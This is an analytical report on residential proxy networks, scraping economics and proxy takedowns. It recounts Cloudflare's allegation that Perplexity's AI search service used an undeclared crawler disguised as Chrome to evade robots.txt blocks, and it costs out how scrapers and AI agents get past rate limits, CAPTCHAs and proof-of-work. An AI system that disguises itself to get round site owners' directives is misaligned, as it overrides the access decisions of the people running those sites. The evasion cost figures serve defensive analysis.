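In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of hiding some of its crawling. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still obtain their content after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked both of the names its bots use. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare investigated. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity questions about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained detailed information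 from them.

According to Corral and colleagues, when Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, an undeclared crawler appeared that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between autonomous systems. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to it, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. Cloudflare does not say in its post that the changing addresses were residential.

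For comparison, Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped, and no other visitor took its place.

In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that the 3 to 6 million requests Cloudflare had attributed to it were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that many customers could be using at once. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. By that account, Perplexity made at most 1.5% of those requests.

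CyberScoop reports that a Perplexity spokesman had earlier called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch", and said that its screenshots showed no content had been accessed and that the bot "isn't even ours". Even if BrowserBase ran the browser, Perplexity would still have been the operator behind any request it sent through the service.

The test on new domains is strong evidence that Perplexity's service caused those visits, because hardly anyone else knew the sites existed and the answers contained their content. But the test doesn't establish who sent the millions of other requests. Cloudflare linked those to Perplexity with a fingerprint built from machine learning and network signals, which its post doesn't detail. If the fingerprint described BrowserBase's browser, it would match every BrowserBase customer.

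Both companies could therefore be partly right. Cloudflare may have identified the software correctly but attributed too much of its traffic to one operator. BrowserBase's customer records could show how much of the traffic was that operator's, but websites cannot see them.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler's signature to a blocking rule available to all its customers. If Cloudflare was mistaken and the signature matched BrowserBase traffic in general, the rule would also have blocked companies that had nothing to do with the dispute.

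Perplexity also argued that its requests were not crawling, because it fetches pages when a user asks a question. Even if different rules should apply to such fetches, that doesn't explain why a fetcher would need to present itself as Chrome after a site had blocked it by name.

### Does AI drive the demand for home addresses?

AI companies want fresh web content, but many sites now block their crawlers. iTnews reports that blocks on corporate and data-centre IP addresses have pushed some of these companies towards residential proxies. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, has observed that scraping often increases when sites block AI bots, because demand for the data remains. Riley Kilmer of the proxy-tracking firm Spur told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that scrapers working for language models often turn to home IP addresses when a site restricts access, for example by requiring a login.

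Proxy providers also credit AI for their growth. Bright Data claims 14 of the top 20 language-model labs as customers, annualised revenue of more than $300 million, and growth above 50% a year. Alarum Technologies (2026), the parent of the proxy provider NetNut, reported first-quarter revenue of $11.7 million, up 64%, and attributed the rise to strong AI demand. Alarum is a listed company, so its reported revenue is decent evidence that it is growing, but the explanation is still its own. Neither company's total shows how much revenue came from residential proxies.

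*Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?*, by Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks, calls this kind of marketing "AI washing". Synthient accepts that AI brings in significant revenue, but says most of the proxy traffic it observes is still used to abuse banks, advertising networks and online shops. It says talk of AI helps providers look respectable.

Synthient's evidence comes mainly from Popa, a large botnet whose devices carried traffic for IPIDEA and NetNut. Video streaming and media made up 41.0% of the domains that Popa's traffic targeted. Synthient infers, with moderate confidence, that much of this traffic was scraping, bot activity and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. Advertising made up another 9.3%, mostly fraud. In February 2026 data from one of IPIDEA's SDKs, advertising fraud, attacks on devices inside home networks and password attacks were by far the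 largest uses.

A list of domains doesn't show why the requests were made. A company collecting videos to train a model would also fall under "video streaming and media", so the largest category could include AI work. Synthient also concentrates on high-risk providers, where crime is probably more common than at a provider that checks its customers. It notes that one high-paying customer can change the mix considerably.

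DataDome's *Inside Kimwolf Traffic* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern for Kimwolf, another botnet whose operators rent out infected devices. On the websites that DataDome protects, the overwhelming majority of requests from addresses linked to Kimwolf went to ordinary web pages, which DataDome interprets as large-scale scraping. Login pages also received significant traffic. The scraping isn't necessarily connected to AI, because the material included product data and prices, which retailers' competitors wanted long before language models existed.

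Other evidence for AI's role is weaker than it sounds. In Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*, Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise says AI scrapers "have massively driven up demand" for these networks. But GreyNoise's (2026) report is based on 4 billion malicious sessions aimed at devices on the edge of company networks. A scraper copying news articles would have no reason to contact those devices, so the data cannot be used to measure how much scraping there is.

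Sundvall and Brunsdon of the network-security company Infoblox, who worked with Synthient, call AI-related scraping a major driver of demand for residential proxies. They found that monthly domain-name lookups for residential proxy services on Infoblox customers' networks rose from nearly 400 billion in January 2025 to more than 500 billion by April 2026. Those lookups measure how active the proxy software is, but not what people use the proxies for.

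The number of available addresses is also a poor measure of demand. Kilmer told KrebsOnSecurity that Spur had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days and called the growth "insane", but Bright Data and Oxylabs, another large provider, disputed Spur's figures for their networks. Botnets had also added many devices to the market, which would increase the number of addresses even if demand stayed the same. Ben Brundage, Synthient's founder, told iTnews that networks relying on botnets were largely responsible for falling costs.

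In the same article, Brundage said that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand", a few months before his company called the providers' claims overstated. Both statements can be true. If a network carries 100 units of traffic, all of it fraud, and AI companies then add 50, AI accounts for all of the growth but only a third of the traffic. Something like this seems the most likely explanation, with AI customers concentrated at the large commercial providers and fraud at the networks that depend on botnets. None of these sources measures AI's share of the traffic.

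Most of this demand comes from bulk collection, and very little of the evidence concerns agents that shop or fill in forms for a user. The company that ends up with bulk-collected data may never send a request itself. In October 2025, Reddit sued Oxylabs and several other proxy providers, alleging that they had disguised scrapers as ordinary people and taken Reddit's content from Google's search results. Oxylabs told KrebsOnSecurity that it would defend itself and that no company should claim ownership of public data that isn't its own. If Reddit is right about the method, its server logs would not contain those requests, and Google's would show them as visits from households.

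## What does it cost to get around a rate limit?

A cap on requests per address works only if addresses are hard to get. If a site accepts r requests per address per hour, a client that wants to make Q requests in an hour needs Q/r addresses. With a limit of 100 per hour, a million requests in an hour require 10,000 addresses. Spreading them over a day reduces that to about 417, because each address can then make 2,400 requests.

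Ten thousand addresses is a small number in this market. Quandt's count implies that about 2.6 million proxy addresses were active on a given day. Proxyway sent 3.6 million requests through each of several residential networks over three weeks for *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026), its yearly comparison of commercial providers. The largest network returned 3.24 million different addresses, so about nine in ten requests came from an address new to the test.

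Providers mostly charge by the gigabyte. With a few exceptions, a customer pays the same for a million pages whether the traffic goes through 400 homes or 400,000. If a site halves its limit per address, a scraper needs twice as many addresses, but its bill stays the same.

### The price of a page

The cost of fetching a page through a residential proxy is the page's size multiplied by the price per gigabyte. At an illustrative $4 per gigabyte, a 2 MB page with images costs $0.008 and a 100 KB page of text costs $0.0004. The other rows use prices Proxyway collected in March and April 2026.

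| Price per gigabyte | 2 MB page | 100 KB page |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 (illustration) | $0.0080 | $0.00040 |
| $3.75 (median when buying 5 GB) | $0.0075 | $0.00038 |
| $2.25 (median when buying 500 GB) | $0.0045 | $0.00023 |
| $0.50 (grey market) | $0.0010 | $0.00005 |

The grey market consists largely of shops that sell access to botnets, where a gigabyte sometimes costs as little as $0.15.

Residential proxy prices fell by up to 75% between 2023 and 2025, then levelled off at the larger providers, according to Proxyway. By spring 2026, two of these providers charged roughly 10% to 50% more than a year earlier, a third charged about twice as much because it had ended a standing discount, and a fourth had halved its prices. Most providers told Proxyway they expected prices to stabilise, since finding home connections costs money and botnet takedowns may also affect supply. *How Much Do Residential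 Proxies Cost?*, a price comparison by the proxy seller Databay, lists small purchases from four providers at $2.75 to $7.35 per gigabyte on October 30, 2026.

Small buyers pay more per gigabyte for proxies. In *Cheapest Proxies for Low-Volume*, Karatas (2026) found a provider that charged $5.50 per gigabyte for 10 GB and $2.20 at its lowest rate.

Some requests fail and have to be repeated. In Proxyway's tests on Amazon, Google and Instagram, the median success rate through residential networks was 74.43%. At that rate, a client needs an average of 1/0.7443 = 1.34 attempts per page. This raises the cost by up to about a third, but the increase can be smaller because a refusal is often a smaller download than the page. The success rate also depends on the quality of the testers' scraper, and the providers knew about the tests in advance.

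Data-centre proxies cost a median of $0.54 per gigabyte when buying 50 GB, compared with $3.00 for residential ones. Data-centre proxies fail more often, succeeding 57% of the time on Amazon and Google, but a successful page still costs over four times as much through a residential proxy. Filtering out data-centre traffic therefore has some value even though scrapers can get around it, because they have to use the more expensive proxies to do so.

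### Challenges, accounts and the model

Software that solves CAPTCHAs is cheap. In May, one commercial solver charged $0.40 to $3 per thousand challenges, according to a price list published by xpay (2026). Prices have barely changed in years. hCaptcha's *How much is Google’s bot detection really worth?*, using data that ended in 2019, put the cost of breaking Google's reCAPTCHA at under $1 per thousand, and the standard versions cost $0.80 to $1 on the 2026 list. hCaptcha competes with Google, but the later prices support its figure.

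In late 2025, solving CAPTCHAs with general-purpose AI models cost more than paying people to solve them. Human solvers charged 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge. *COGNITION* (2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. For eleven of the types, mostly recognition puzzles, a success cost less than 10 cents. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a puzzle 60% of the time has a 94% chance of solving at least one in three attempts.

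Six types of CAPTCHA, including counting dots on dice and rotating an image to match another, cost ten to a hundred times more per success for models to solve than the easy ones. Stronger and cheaper models have probably narrowed that gap. The test was offline, so it did not include the checks on the visitor's browser that accompany many real CAPTCHAs.

Creating an account usually costs more than fetching a page. Many sites text a code to a new user's phone, and sellers offer phone numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices from a year of market data. Verifying one account cost $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The global average was $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts,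 one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

An agent's operator also has to pay for the model's computation. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read and $14 per million written, according to *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether scraping agents comply with the law. The fact-checking system described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) read about 11,000 tokens per claim and spent an average of $0.013 per claim on the model, while the scraping service it used charged $0.006 per page.

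### A bulk scraper and an agent buying boots

Suppose a scraper collects a million text pages, 100 GB in total, at $2.84 per gigabyte, the average price for that volume. It gets one challenge per hundred pages, at $1 per thousand challenges. The agent buying boots opens 20 pages of 2 MB each over residential bandwidth at $3.75 per gigabyte, and gets one challenge. Its model uses 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per page, at GPT-5.2's prices. Both the scraper and the agent have the failure rate found in Proxyway's tests.

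| Cost | Million text pages | One purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Home bandwidth | $284 | $0.15 |
| Repeated requests | $98 | $0.05 |
| Challenges | $10 | $0.001 |
| Accounts | None | None (the user's own) |
| Model | None | $0.43 |
| Total | $392 | $0.63 |

Bandwidth, including the repeated requests, makes up 97% of the scraper's costs. The model makes up about two thirds of the agent's costs, and using a residential proxy adds about 20 cents to the cost of buying a pair of boots.

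Other assumptions would change these shares. If the site showed a challenge on every page, the scraper would pay $1,000 for challenges, more than it would pay for bandwidth. If the scraper used a model to read every page at $0.013 each, the model would cost $13,000. With a cheaper model, bandwidth could become the agent's largest cost.

A limit of 100 requests an hour per IP address wouldn't affect an agent that opens 20 pages for one customer, but it would affect a cloud operator with many customers. If the operator's agents make 1,000 purchases an hour and open 20 pages for each, they send 20,000 requests an hour and need at least 200 addresses, even if every customer is an ordinary shopper.

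### When evasion pays

Evasion pays as long as

v > c + p × L

where v is the value of a request to the client, c is its cost, p is the chance that the site detects it, and L is what the client loses if that happens.

According to *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (2026), Google's official search interface costs $5 per thousand queries after the first hundred each day. For someone who could use that interface, v, the gain from scraping a page of search results, is therefore at most $0.005. The bulk scraper's average cost is about $0.0004 per page, so scraping is worthwhile only if p × L is less than about $0.0046.

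If a detected scraper loses only its address, L is close to zero, because the provider supplies another at no extra charge. Scraping is then profitable even if the site detects a large share of the requests. If the site requires a login and an account costs $0.12, the site has to close each account after an average of about 26 requests to make scraping unprofitable, since 26 × $0.0046 is roughly $0.12.

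Selling access can also reduce evasion, because a lower official price leaves a scraper less to save by getting around the limit. If the price fell to $1 per thousand requests, a scraper could save at most $0.001 per request.

When a request is valuable enough, the cost of getting around a rate limit hardly matters. A ticket reseller who expects to make $50 on a seat won't be put off if the cost of an automated purchase rises from $0.63 to $6. As this would predict, Synthient found that the proxy traffic it tracked was concentrated on "high-value" targets such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart. To deter the reseller, the site has to detect the purchase and cancel it, or limit something the reseller can't easily buy more of.

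### Can a site charge in computation instead?

Proof of work makes each visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it gets a page. This is meant to raise the cost for someone who makes a million requests while barely affecting someone who makes ten.

Proof of work began as a defence against spam. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, considered how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. Clayton later summarised the problem in a mailing-list discussion, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, saying that any work light enough for honest senders is too light to stop spammers.

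Anubis, the proof-of-work tool in the honeysite experiment, has the same problem. It requires the browser to find a number that, when combined with a given text, produces a hash (a fixed-length string computed from the data) starting with a set number of zeros. The browser can only do this by trial and error, which takes an average of 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts at the default difficulty of four zeros. The resulting token is valid for a week.

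In *Anubis*, Ormandy calculated what getting these tokens would cost a crawler. A virtual machine from Google's free tier could make about 2 million attempts a second, enough for 32 tokens. He estimated the number of sites using the project from its 11,508 stars on GitHub. Getting a token for each site would take six minutes, so the cost is practically zero.

That estimate assumes one token per site, but a scraper that rotates addresses may need one for each address. In a Hacker News discussion with Symbiote, another user redid the calculation for 500,000 addresses and got 4.3 hours of computing, which would cost about 10 cents.

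A site can raise the difficulty, and each step multiplies the work by 16. At difficulty 6, the same half a million tokens would cost about $26. That is still little for a scraper, but the wait is already too long for people. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux project's site kernel.org, reported that bots were solving difficulty 5 and that at difficulty 6 only "extremely patient people" could use the site. In the same discussion, someone complained that a laptop had taken over three minutes to pass the check. A scraper can solve the puzzle on a fast server, but a visitor has to solve it in a browser on whatever device they own.

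*Security Without Detection* (2025) is much more favourable to proof-of-work, estimating that 10,000 attempts would cost an attacker about $147 and the defender about half a cent. But its baseline values the attacker's time at $50 an hour, even though a scraper's machines can solve puzzles in parallel without anyone waiting. If the paper's difficulty setting of 20 means 20 binary zeros, Ormandy's free machine could complete all 10,000 attempts in under an hour and a half, for about 3 cents at the rate in the Hacker News calculation.

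A site could also give the puzzle only to suspicious visitors. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed this for email, using a spam filter to select who has to solve one. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode works similarly, according to Fayolle and colleagues. A website could select visitors with the timing test for relayed connections. A real customer flagged by mistake would then lose a few seconds rather than access to the shop. However, the puzzle would still be cheap for a scraper to solve.

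Running a language model costs far more. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a challenge for services that welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts. The client reads a long generated report and answers a question about it. Eight models answered correctly 96.5% of the time and used an average of 1,647 tokens. At GPT-5.2's prices, that costs between 0.3 and 2.3 cents, depending on how many of the tokens the model writes. An Anubis token at the default difficulty costs less than a ten-thousandth of that. An agent's operator would notice the cost but could probably bear it, while a script's owner would have to start paying for a model. The method fails if attackers learn the templates behind the questions, so the service has to keep them secret and replace them regularly.

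### Limits on things that cost money

A per-account limit differs from a per-address limit because each additional account costs money. If a $0.12 account can load 100 pages before it needs replacing, it adds $0.0012 to the cost of each page, four times the bandwidth cost of a text page in the bulk example. If it can load only ten, it adds $0.012. Unlike a harder puzzle, a per-account limit barely affects honest customers, who need only one account.

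The price of an account depends partly on policies the website doesn't control. The University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. If a site accepts phone numbers from any country, buyers can use numbers from the cheapest one.

A shop can limit purchases per payment card. If the limit is one pair of limited-edition boots per card, the woman's agent can still buy her a pair, but a reseller who wants 200 pairs needs 200 cards. Someone with stolen cards can still get around the limit. A limit per account also does little against people testing stolen passwords, since they try each account only once or twice and didn't have to buy the accounts.

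Some sites can't require a login without defeating their purpose. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* says that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would go against its mission. It adds that bots are hard to tell apart, so limits aimed at one badly behaved bot can affect everyone who reuses the content. Credentials that count a visitor's requests without revealing the visitor's identity could eventually help such sites.

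### What sites and households pay

Crawler traffic costs sites money whether or not it passes through home internet connections. *Web Data Diminishes* reports that Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, received a $5,000 bandwidth bill after one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes. The IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure* reports that bandwidth used to download images, videos and other files from Wikimedia's sites had grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

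Page counts can understate the load that bots put on a site. Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Readers tend to request the same popular pages, which a site can serve from stored copies, but crawlers request the less popular pages too.

Site owners also pay for bot protection. The United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* reports that Google cut reCAPTCHA's free allowance from a million checks a month to 10,000 and introduced an $8 monthly fee for the standard tier. hCaptcha lists its enterprise version at $1 or more per thousand checks, about what a solver charges to get past a thousand. But the site has to check its human visitors as well. At those rates, a site with a million visitors, 90% of them people, pays $1,000 for the checks,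 while the bots' owners pay about $100 to defeat them. Anubis and Cloudflare's basic tools are free for site owners, but visitors still have to wait.

Blocking an address mainly hurts the household that uses it. If a shop responds to the million-page scraper by blocking 10,000 exit nodes for a day, the scraper switches to other homes, while the families at the blocked addresses can't reach the shop. If one in a hundred of those families would have visited that day, the shop turns away 100 families. The number could be far higher where many households share each address.

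Many mobile users routinely share an IP address, so shops are reluctant to block one and risk shutting out real customers. Proxies on mobile connections used to cost two or three times as much as those on home connections. By spring 2026, they cost only about a tenth more, with Proxyway's median prices for 500 GB at $2.48 per GB for mobile and $2.25 for home.

### Where a per-address limit still works

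Serving the 73 terabytes cost Read the Docs about 7 cents per gigabyte. If the crawler had fetched them through residential proxies at $1.94 per gigabyte, the average price when buying 1,000 GB, its operator would have paid about $142,000. Even at the lowest grey-market price, the cost would have been about $11,000. A per-address limit combined with a filter on data-centre addresses can therefore protect large files such as videos, datasets and software packages, because few collectors will pay that much to get them.

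A rate limit also restrains clients that don't change their address, such as a student's badly written script, a declared crawler on a fixed IP range, or a local agent stuck in a loop. None of these is trying to evade the limit, but any of them can overload a small server.

A per-address limit helps least with pages that are small to send but hard to produce. SourceHut, a site for open-source software projects, has pages that show who last changed each line of a file. These pages are mostly text, but the server has to search the project's history to build each one. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports founder Drew DeVault's complaint that crawlers were requesting such pages from tens of thousands of mostly residential addresses. No address made more than one request in any period he measured, so even a limit of two per period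 would not have stopped them. Such a site can cap the total number of these pages it builds for all visitors who aren't logged in. This doesn't require attributing requests to anyone, but honest visitors have to compete with the crawlers for the same allowance.

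## Do takedowns of proxy networks make traffic traceable again?

An exit node relays traffic only on commands from a proxy provider's server. If investigators shut down the servers that control the television in Lyon, visits from its address should once again come from somebody in the flat. Takedowns are mainly meant to stop crime, but they would also let websites trust home addresses again.

US authorities and their partners dismantled one such network, 911 S5, in 2024. It had infected more than 19 million IP addresses, according to the Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. In 2026, Google and its partners acted against two even more prominent networks within six months, and other companies measured what happened to those networks' addresses.

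### IPIDEA lost its servers and became a reseller

IPIDEA, a Chinese company, ran at least 13 proxy brands. The brands looked independent and included 922 Proxy, Luna Proxy and Galleon VPN (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). In January, Google obtained court orders to take down the domains that ran the network and those that advertised it (Uren, 2026, *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal*). Google also linked more than 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows files to IPIDEA's servers (Babu, 2026, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*). Play Protect, the security software built into certified Android devices, began removing the apps.

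Before the takedown, the network company Lumen saw an average of 8.5 million devices a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers, and it thought the true number was 10 to 11 million. The day after Google's announcement, it still saw about 5 million. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* gives these figures, which amount to a drop of about 40%. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's actions would remove more than nine million Android devices, but Lumen's count came too early to test that forecast.

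In one week in January, Google saw more than 550 threat groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, using addresses it had identified as IPIDEA exit nodes. But most of IPIDEA's addresses were also in other providers' pools, so some groups may have bought their access elsewhere. The figure is good evidence that criminals and spies used these home connections, but weaker evidence that IPIDEA sold them the access.

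IPIDEA stayed in business by selling other companies' exit nodes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that proxy operators who lose their devices buy capacity from competitors. Customers also moved to other networks. In Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026), Synthient's Ben Brundage says NetNut became significantly more popular after the IPIDEA takedown. Some of the first-quarter growth that Alarum, NetNut's parent company, credited to AI demand may therefore have come from IPIDEA's former customers.

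### The seizure of NetNut

In June, researchers from several security firms linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet that had been forcing consumer TV boxes to relay traffic for four years, according to Krebs on Security (2026). On July 2, the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized hundreds of domains. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices. Google estimated that the network had at least two million devices. In one week in June, it had seen 316 threat clusters (sets of related malicious activity) using suspected NetNut exit nodes.

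Alarum is listed on Nasdaq, which is unusual for the owner of an alleged botnet. Before the seizure, it disputed that NetNut was a botnet and reserved the right to sue over damaging reports. Afterwards, it promised to cooperate fully with law enforcement in investigating "any misuse of its infrastructure". In *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, Poireault (2026) quotes this statement and reports that two research groups had found direct links between Alarum's leadership and the original developers of Popa's software. In a later update, Alarum Technologies said that it still did not know the exact root cause of the disruption. It had started an external investigation and cut a third of its staff, and was considering whether to restore the service.

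### Where the addresses went

The NetNut takedown clearly worked against that one company's service. Layer3 Intel, which sells data on proxy addresses, was already sending about 2 million requests an hour through NetNut when the seizure began. Its *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports that the number of exit addresses Layer3 saw each hour fell from about 1.2 million to almost none in roughly 60 hours.

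Layer3 had recorded 33 million NetNut IP addresses in the previous 30 days. (Google's figure of two million devices could still be about right, since home IP addresses change and NetNut also used partners' networks.) Layer3 then checked how many of the 33 million appeared on other proxy networks over the next 14 days. Because many addresses drop out of use anyway, it repeated the check for early June, when NetNut was running normally.

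| When NetNut last used the address | Seen on another network within 14 days, June | Seen on another network within 14 days, after the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days before | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days before | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days before | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days before | 37.1% | 35.2% |

Layer3 estimates from the differences between the two columns that the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market, or 3% of NetNut's monthly total.

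This is probably an underestimate. In June, customers could still rent an address through NetNut even if no other network offered it, and Layer3's method doesn't count the loss of that option after the seizure. Its figures imply that NetNut had used about 6.2 million of the addresses in the final two days. Layer3 counts about 465,000 of these as removed, but up to 1.3 million did not reappear.

Of the addresses NetNut had used most recently, 78.8% appeared on another proxy network within two weeks. For a website, this figure matters more than either estimate, because a request from one of those addresses could still come from a stranger. Some may have reappeared because of a different device, perhaps one in another home that shares the address, but the website couldn't tell the difference.

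### Why one takedown leaks

Suppose the television in Lyon has a clock app containing NetNut's code and a card game containing a rival's. Seizing NetNut's domains cuts off the clock app, but the card game's connection stays open, so the television can still relay requests through it. To make the address trustworthy again, investigators would have to cut off every proxy network that uses it.

Most of the shared addresses must have reached the other networks by some route other than NetNut, probably through suppliers that sell to several providers or devices that run several SDKs. If the other networks had mainly been reselling NetNut's devices, most of the shared addresses should have disappeared from those networks when NetNut went down. But in the table, the share of the most recently used addresses seen elsewhere fell by only 7.5 percentage points.

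This problem extends well beyond NetNut. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports overlaps of 74% to 88% between providers, and nearly 79 million addresses across six of them in 90 days.

When providers share proxy addresses, the addresses are easier to list, because a list-maker can find each one through any provider that offers it. Layer3 reports that by July Google Search had begun showing CAPTCHAs to visitors from known proxy addresses if their browsers had no cookies or history. A family at one of these addresses that regularly uses Google would usually avoid the challenge. The CAPTCHAs make scraping more expensive without anyone having to remove the exit nodes, but they don't identify the scraper.

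Layer3 suspects that Google's real reason for the takedowns was to protect search results from scrapers. Its evidence is mostly the timing and which networks Google left alone. Google says it acted because criminals and spies abused the networks, and there is plenty of evidence that they did, but Google also has a commercial interest in which networks survive.

### Going after a shared supplier

A third action, announced on November 2, targeted a company that supplied exit nodes to several networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, deliberately put a backdoor in more than 1.3 million TV boxes and sold access to criminal affiliates. The affiliates used that access to install their own software, including proxy code.

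According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), infected boxes routinely downloaded software from NetNut, Oxylabs-owned Honeygain, and several other proxy providers. The downloads alone don't establish what each provider knew about the boxes.

Cutting off a box at the manufacturer's level can disconnect it from several proxy brands at once, so fewer devices should remain available through other brands. Google also disrupted the affiliates' own control domains and expects this to cut off at least 10 million more devices. Brundage calls the figure of 1.3 million "highly conservative". But these are estimates of devices, and a check like Layer3's would be needed to find out how many of the addresses have left the market.

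Residential proxies were still in plentiful supply that autumn. In *Your IP, Their Traffic*, Corrons and Rubín (2026) counted proxy software on the Windows computers that their security company, Gen, protects. In September, about 1.47 million active users had Bright Data's software, 664,000 had software from Hola, another provider, and about 474,000 still had NetNut's, nearly three months after the seizure. An installed program isn't necessarily a working exit node, but it could become one again if it can find a new server.

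Investors also still seem willing to fund the industry. In October, Oxylabs relaunched under the name Source with $130 million from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus, at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion.

It is hard to tell whether the takedowns raised prices, because Proxyway's spring figures and Databay's late October figures cover different sets of providers. Even a large increase would affect scrapers much more than shopping agents. If home bandwidth doubled in price, the million-page scrape from the earlier example would cost $774 instead of $392, while running the agent to buy the boots would cost 83 cents instead of 63.

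### What would have to follow a takedown

App stores can remove proxy code from devices that a takedown has only disconnected. LG and Samsung have banned it from their television apps, and Play Protect now blocks apps with IPIDEA's or NetNut's code. But many of the cheap TV boxes in botnets run unofficial versions of Android without Play Protect, as Krebs on Security points out. Buyers may also need to install proxy software before these boxes will stream the pirated films they were sold for.

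Testing devices before sale has limits too. Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests, but Videostrong evaded the tests by loading its malware just after the owner first turned on the box. Google says it has fixed that weakness. IST therefore suggests working with retailers as well as app stores, since a retailer can stop selling a box regardless of what software it runs. It also asks whether the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, would help or hinder such efforts.

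Internet providers could block the connection between an exit node and its gateway. This would stop the relaying without taking the household offline, and it would work whatever websites the proxy customers visit. Google has asked internet providers to block malicious control servers. The classifier built by Ali and colleagues suggests that internet providers could find most gateway connections. A proxy provider can move its gateways, so the blocklist would need constant updating. Internet providers would also need a policy for people who knowingly sell their bandwidth, because their devices make the same kind of connection.

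Courts could act faster. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on civil takedowns for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Uren that criminals move in seconds while the legal process can take months. She recommends that Congress create a specialised court, and that the government provide templates for the evidence in the meantime. Faster courts would help most if investigators acted against several connected providers at once, before any could buy replacement capacity from the others.

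### The industry's case, and its checks on customers

Proxy providers are right that home IP addresses have lawful uses. A retailer can compare the prices that shoppers in another country see, and an advertiser can check that its ads appear where it paid for them to. Other uses include testing apps and investigating fraud. Bright Data's customers include NBCUniversal, Deloitte and McDonald's, according to Corrons and Rubín. But a corporate security chief told Whittaker that the legitimate uses do not justify the harm these networks cause.

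Neither argument establishes how much of the traffic is lawful, but a price check doesn't require an exit node that runs without its owner's knowledge. In *The Ethics Problem the Industry Can’t Ignore*, the proxy seller Evomi names explicit, informed consent as one of only two sustainable models for the industry. It also warns that very cheap pools with tens of millions of addresses often depend on code hidden in free apps.

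Existing voluntary standards are largely promises by individual companies. Bright Data advertises identity checks on customers, opt-in consent from device owners, compliance officers and transparency reports. Google wants providers that claim ethical sourcing to support that claim with "transparent, auditable proof of user consent".

Layer3 argues that Bright Data could not meet this standard for a large part of its pool. It found that 28% of NetNut's final-month addresses were still reachable through Bright Data in the two weeks after the shutdown. This doesn't prove that Bright Data used hijacked devices, because someone may have agreed to share their phone's connection while an infected TV box used the same home network and therefore the same address. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct, which is a good reason to ask for an audit.

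An audit would also have to check whether people understood what they agreed to. In a survey of US consumers by Corrons and Rubín's company, only 8.8% correctly identified how residential proxies work, although 17.2% said they currently used an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth. After an explanation, 76.5% said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their home.

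Checks on customers would do more for attribution than checks on consent, because they give the provider a name to match with a request. But customers can avoid one company's checks by buying from another, which often offers the same addresses. Layer3 found 59% of Bright Data's observed exit addresses on at least one competing network. The checks would have to apply to resellers too, and each reseller would have to keep records of its own customers.

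### What seized records could reveal

The FBI's notice said the NetNut action targeted the platform's infrastructure, "its administrators and its users", according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Glancy Law. Seizing a domain lets investigators redirect later connections to a server they control, which can reveal devices and customers that are still trying to connect. To identify earlier users, they need the provider's stored records, such as its customer database, which seizing a domain doesn't by itself give them.

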